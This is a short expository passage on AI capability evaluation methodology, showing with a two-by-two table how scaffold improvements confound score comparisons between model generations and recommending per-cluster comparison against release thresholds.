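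Comparisons over time have the same problem, since scaffolds improve along with models. Suppose last year's model scored 40 percent with last year's scaffold, and this year's model scores 65 with a new one. Running all four combinations shows where the gain came from:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 percent | 52 percent |
| New model | 48 percent | 65 percent |

The old model would have achieved about half of the 25-point rise with the new scaffold. It has therefore become more dangerous since its release and may need a new assessment. The new scaffold also adds more to the new model's score (17 points) than to the old model's (12), so an evaluator who kept the old scaffold for continuity would understate how far the new model has advanced.

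On a mixed suite, the evaluator should compare these results separately for each cluster, since a new scaffold might add 30 points on network attacks and nothing on biology questions. For a release decision, the evaluator should compare each cluster's tailored score with that cluster's threshold. The score with a common scaffold is still useful for tracking trends, and it takes little work to produce because it needs no new tuning. ARC Prize followed this pattern when it published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores and used the one from the Standard harness for comparisons with other models.
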